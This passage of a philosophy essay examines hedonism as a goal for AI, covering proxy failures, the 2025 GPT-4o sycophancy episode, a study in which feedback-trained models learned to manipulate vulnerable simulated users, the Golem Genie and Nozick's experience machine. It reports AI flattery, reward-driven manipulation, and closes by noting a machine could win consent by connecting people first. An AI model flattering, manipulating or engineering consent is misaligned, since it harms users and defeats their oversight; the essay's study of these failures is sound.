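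This repair causes another problem. Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 10 and the dead count as 0. Once anyone has died, the minimum is 0 whatever the machine does, so every act scores the same. The machine could break ties by comparing the next least happy person, and so on up the list, but then preventing one more death would take priority over any improvement in everyone else's lives. Hibbard worried that one inconsolably unhappy person could stop the machine from serving others, and on a literal reading of his rule, every dead person would have that effect.

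Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that giving the machine more freedom to interpret "happiness" would replace these traps with another danger. A strict definition makes the machine behave mechanically, like the robot in the film *I, Robot* that saves a detective from drowning instead of a child because the child is slightly less likely to survive. A loose definition could let it justify terrible acts. If the machine learns the meaning from human behaviour, it will probably learn human failings as well. Arvan thinks the machine should keep negotiating meanings with people, as they do with each other. That would keep people involved, but it suits a machine that gives advice better than one that acts too fast for people to interrupt.

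The smiling dolls show that the proxy for happiness fails, but they are no argument against hedonism. Nobody feels anything in a universe full of them, so a hedonist would be as appalled as anyone else.

### The approval button

A milder failure of this kind happened in 2025. On 25 April OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the model flattered them. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

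Companies train such models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several measures. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

A small change in weights can make a machine choose a flattering answer over an honest one. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the main measure and 5 on approval, and a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the machine maximises a weighted average of the two, the flattering answer scores higher once approval has more than a third of the weight.

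| Weight on main measure | Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Neither answer has changed, but training now favours the flattering one.

Most worryingly, OpenAI reported that the model had done well in its standard evaluations before release, and that the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model anyway. Asking users whether they liked the model could hardly have exposed the problem, because user approval was the measure that had helped to cause it. OpenAI did not claim that approval was the only cause, so the episode can't show how much harm it would do by itself.

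Williams, Carroll and colleagues isolated the effect in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training language models to earn approval from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everybody else. This would barely show in an average score across all users. Real people may be harder or easier to exploit than the simulated users.

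In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had participants discuss interpersonal conflicts, including some from their own lives, with either a flattering or a less flattering model. The flattering model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

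A hedonist can explain what went wrong in these cases. The click records a moment's approval, but the hedonist wants to count happiness over the user's whole life and everyone else's, including that of the friend who never gets an apology. So these cases are evidence against using approval to measure happiness, but they leave open whether happiness is the right thing to maximise. They would begin to be evidence against hedonism only if the flattery kept someone happy for life and harmed nobody, and we still thought it was bad for them.

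### A machine that measures pleasure perfectly

To test hedonism itself, we have to suppose that the proxy works. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, do this with a "Golem Genie", an immensely powerful being that enforces any moral theory exactly as stated throughout the universe. They admit that nobody can predict exactly what such a machine would do, but suggest a likely result for each of several theories.

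If the theory says to maximise pleasure, the genie might convert all available matter into tiny digital minds, each repeating the most pleasant experience possible. If the theory counts only human pleasure, the genie could alter our brains instead. On one neuroscientific account, certain brain regions add a "pleasure gloss" to sensations that are not pleasant in themselves. The genie could make these regions add as much gloss as possible to something easy to provide, such as lying still on the ground.

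Other theories do no better. A genie that minimises human suffering could painlessly kill everyone. One that satisfies human desires could rewire people to want only to lie on the ground, which is easier than running a world that gives them what they want now. The rewiring would also stop people's desires from conflicting. A preference utilitarian might answer that only the desires people had before the rewiring count, but would then have to say which desires count when people change their minds in the ordinary way.

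Muehlhauser and Helm conclude from our dislike of the pleasure-filled universe that pleasure is not all we value. This is an argument against hedonism if the digital minds really feel pleasure, because the machine has then done what is right according to hedonism. Good used the same argument against pleasure-fields in 1962, and a hedonist can answer both versions by denying that the result is absurd. The argument can also confuse felt pleasure with a reward signal. Muehlhauser and Helm consider defining pleasure as anything that functions as a reward signal, in which case the genie could fill its surroundings with minds that each raise a number as high as possible. If those minds feel nothing pleasant, the genie has produced only a substitute for pleasure, as it did with the smiling dolls.

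A program written to maximise pleasure would still need settings that the goal does not specify, such as whether a trillion identical minds count a trillion times or once. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism?*, call these settings "free variables" and point out that people's intuitions about the best values conflict. Although a person can go through life without settling most of them, a machine that could build those minds would first have to settle how to count them, and might do so by accident.

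### Giving the machine pleasure of its own

In *AI safety engineering through introduction of self-reference into felicific calculus* (2014), Andrew Majot and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, tried to revive Bentham's felicific calculus. They argue that it may suit artificial agents because it is a kind of "moral mathematics", and they propose synthetic pain, pleasure and empathy to make the calculations easier.

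The idea is attractive because an engineer can give a machine's pleasure any unit and read it off a register, whereas Bentham had no unit for intensity. But a machine's 7 would have no more connection with how Nadia feels than Tomasz's 7 did. Empathy is supposed to make the connection, and might do so if the machine's pain rises whenever hers does. A machine designed to reduce its own pain could then help her, or it could stop observing her, as people sometimes cross the street to avoid a beggar.

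If the machine's own pleasure counts towards the total, and the machine can set its register to a million while Nadia's swim is worth 6, it has little reason to take the pool into account. A hedonist who believes the register records real pleasure would have to accept this, since the machine has become Nozick's utility monster, but one who believes it is only a number should leave it out of the sum. Engineers could cap the register, but the cap would determine how much the machine matters compared with a person.

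### Nozick's tank

A life of engineered pleasure is easier to judge when we imagine living it ourselves. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) describes a tank in which neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You can choose your experiences in advance, from a large library if you like, and once inside you won't know you're there. Nozick asks whether you should plug in for life. You should if how life feels from the inside is all that matters and the machine offers better feelings than you could get elsewhere.

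Nozick thought we would refuse to plug into the experience machine because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, and we could do neither while floating in a tank. *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick’s “The Experience Machine”* describes two other machines he considered. A transformation machine makes us into whatever sort of person we want to be, and a result machine also brings about the results we want in the world. He thought we would refuse these too, because we want to live our own lives in contact with reality.

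The result machine bears most directly on plans for a benevolent maximiser. Suppose a machine cures every disease while a medical researcher sleeps. The patients really recover, but she had hoped to find one of the cures herself. A hedonist can count her disappointment and still say that the cures are worth far more. That seems right to me, though the reply works better for medicine, where the patients' need is urgent, than it would for novels or friendships.

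Whether people would refuse the tank, and why, is partly an empirical question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* lists failures of imagination and status quo bias, a preference for what one already has, among the problems with relying on our reactions. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested for status quo bias by telling people they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave.

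| What participants learned about their real life | Chose to stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| They are a prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Nothing | 46% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick thought, most people should have left in the last two cases. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers found that 84 per cent of participants rejected the machine in a version of the original story. When he asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his life in one, opinion was fairly evenly divided. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that people were also more willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than to enter a tank, which suggests that some of the resistance is to floating in a tank with electrodes attached.

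These results weaken Nozick's argument but do not show that hedonism is right. About half of De Brigard's participants chose to leave a life they knew for one they knew nothing about, which is odd if they cared only about how life feels. The prisoners' choices are also hard to interpret, since someone can prefer a pleasant illusion to prison and still think a real life outside would be better than either. All these people were also choosing between imaginary lives, and people sometimes choose what is worse for them.

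The reversal is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep a maximising machine safe by requiring people's consent. On these figures, about one person in six would agree to enter the tank, but nearly half would agree to stay if they woke up there. A machine could therefore get far more consent by connecting people before asking them.
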